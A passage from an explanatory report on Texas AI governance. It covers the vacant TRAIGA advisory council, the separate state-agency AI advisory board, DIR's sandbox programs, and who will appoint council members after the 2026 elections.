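The legislature created this board through Senate Bill 1964, the 2025 law that also set up DIR's sandbox for state agencies. The board guides the state government's own use of AI tools, according to StateScoop's *Texas governor names AI advisory board members*. The membership suits that job. Six of the eight members are state officials, and Government Technology's *Agency CIOs Compose Half of New Texas AI Advisory Board* reports that four of them run technology for their agencies. The other two work for companies that sell technology services.

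At least one report has credited the board to the wrong law. Strategic Partnerships, a consulting firm, wrote that the board was founded as part of TRAIGA and would be responsible for "regulating the use of AI systems within state agencies". But the only advisory board in Chapter 554 is the optional one that the council may create. "Regulating" is also misleading, since the public-sector board gives advice and DIR adopts the binding rules.

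The two bodies are easy to confuse because both date from the 2025 session, both work with DIR, and their names are similar. But the governor fills only three of the council's seats, all for "members of the public", and six serving state officials don't fit that description well.

### What the vacancies hold up

Chapter 554 assigns nearly all its tasks to the council as a body. If the seats are still empty, most of that work cannot start, although other bodies can do some of it.

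The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* requires the governor to choose the chair "from among the members", so there can be no chair until the council has a member. The governor could fill the post alone by appointing three members and naming one of them chair. Electing a vice chair is harder because the council needs four members for a quorum.

DIR can draft terms for its memorandum with the council, but the council has nobody to negotiate or sign it. The council also cannot hire an executive director, who might otherwise have prepared its first meeting and drafted a budget request for the 2027 legislative session.

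It is unclear whether DIR may create the TRAIGA sandbox without a council to consult, so waiting would be the cautious choice. Participants could rely less on their legal protection if a court might later find that DIR had set up the program improperly.

The council's power to recommend that DIR remove a participant is less of a problem, because Chapter 553 of the Business and Commerce Code gives the same power, on the same grounds, to the state agency that would normally regulate the participant. If a company were testing an AI system that gave dangerous medical advice, a health licensing agency could ask DIR to end the test. DIR would still lack a second opinion from a body that does not license anyone.

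No one else is assigned to conduct and publish the council's study of AI regulation in Texas. The vacancy matters more because the legislature holds a regular session only every two years. The next one begins in January 2027 and lasts less than five months. Members appointed at its start would have to organize themselves, find staff and finish a study within weeks to influence that session. Otherwise, lawmakers might not act on the findings until 2029, unless the governor called a special session on the subject.

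The council's evaluations of regulatory capture and of censorship by technology companies are also on hold. The attorney general can investigate violations of TRAIGA, but a company can have too much influence over its regulators without violating the act.

**Training** is the council's clearest duty, but probably the one where its absence matters least. By August 2026, DIR had certified more than 100 AI awareness programs for public employees, though the law required only five. It had also put its own course on YouTube in April, and Sauerhoff said the course had more than 60,000 views. Views are a poor measure of how many people finished the course or learned from it, but state and local employees can get basic instruction. The gap is in more advanced training, such as how a city should test an AI system before buying it.

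### Has the TRAIGA sandbox opened?

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that DIR had opened the TRAIGA sandbox. DIR's reported "AI sandbox" work with six state agencies is part of a separate program under Senate Bill 1964. DIR first tested that program internally, and its work with the agencies was still at an early stage in August. Industry Insider's account of the same board meeting mentions that the act created the TRAIGA sandbox for private companies but gives no opening date or participants.

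It is also unclear whether the missing council caused the program's delay. DIR would have other work to do either way, including finding the money and arranging how licensing agencies will review applications. Chapter 553 requires DIR to prescribe the application form by rule, so a proposed rule in the *Texas Register*, the state's weekly publication for agency rules, would be an early sign of progress.

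### What can go ahead without members

The attorney general can enforce TRAIGA even if all seven seats are empty, so a company that delays compliance until the council meets risks enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* calls the attorney general's investigative authority broad. Federal law could still interfere with enforcement. Abbott raised that possibility in the Office of the Texas Governor's message on signing the act, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

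The disclosure rules for government agencies do not depend on the council either. DIR has published a standard notice that agencies can use to disclose their use of AI, and Sauerhoff said it satisfies the requirements of both TRAIGA and Senate Bill 1964. DIR can also keep applying its code of ethics for state agencies, because DIR's own board adopted the code.

### Who will make the appointments after the 2026 elections?

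All three appointing offices are about to change hands. Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott in November (CBS News, 2026, *Hinojosa defeats Abbott, makes history as Texas' first Democratic governor in decades*). Voters also removed Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick and gave Democrats control of the Texas House for the first time in more than two decades (Downey, 2026, *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave*). Before the vote, Republican Dustin Burrows was Speaker, and Democrats needed to gain 14 seats for a majority (Guo, 2026, *GOP Speaker Dustin Burrows digs in to keep Texas House red*).

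| Office | Council seats | As of early December 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 3, and the choice of chair | Greg Abbott | Gina Hinojosa |
| Lieutenant governor | 2 | Dan Patrick | Vikki Goodwin |
| Speaker of the House | 2 | Dustin Burrows | To be elected by the House |

The speakership is the least certain of the three because House members choose the speaker when they convene. Klibanoff (2026), in *Texas' "Big Three" set to all be women for the first time*, reported that the House was expected to elect its first female speaker. Downey (2026), in *Katrina Pierson named chair of Texas House GOP Caucus*, reported that on December 5 Democrat Senfronia Thompson was the favorite and the Republican caucus had chosen Shelby Slawson as its candidate.

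Montoya Coggins (2026) noted in *Texas Democrats Make Key Transition Moves* that the new statewide officials do not take office until January. Until then, the outgoing officers can fill the council's seats. If Abbott and Patrick filled all five of theirs, those members would make up both a quorum and a majority, and some could serve until around the end of 2030. Abbott's and Patrick's successors would have no obvious way to remove them. Hinojosa could probably choose a different chair, since Chapter 554 sets no term for that position, but she would have to choose from the existing members.

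If the outgoing officers leave the seats empty, their successors will appoint the whole council. If Thompson becomes speaker, Democrats would make all seven appointments. But Cobler (2026) reported in *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature* that the Senate will remain Republican, so it now matters more whether the governor's three appointees need Senate confirmation, which is unclear.

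Hinojosa will also have a say over the public-sector advisory board, because the terms of all eight of Abbott's appointees expire in September 2027.

### Bills for the 2027 session

Lawmakers could change the council before it meets. Filing for the 2027 session opened on November 9, 2026, and members submitted more than 1,200 bills that day, according to *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session* (Ardary, 2026). No bill to change the council had attracted news coverage by early December, but reporters could easily miss a short amendment to Chapter 554 among so many bills, so the legislature's online bill database is a better guide. Lawmakers can keep filing freely until March.

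A short bill could help by setting a deadline for the first appointments, specifying who serves the shorter initial terms, or letting DIR open the TRAIGA sandbox before the council has members. It would need support in both the House and the Senate, but the appointing officers can fill the seats without new legislation.
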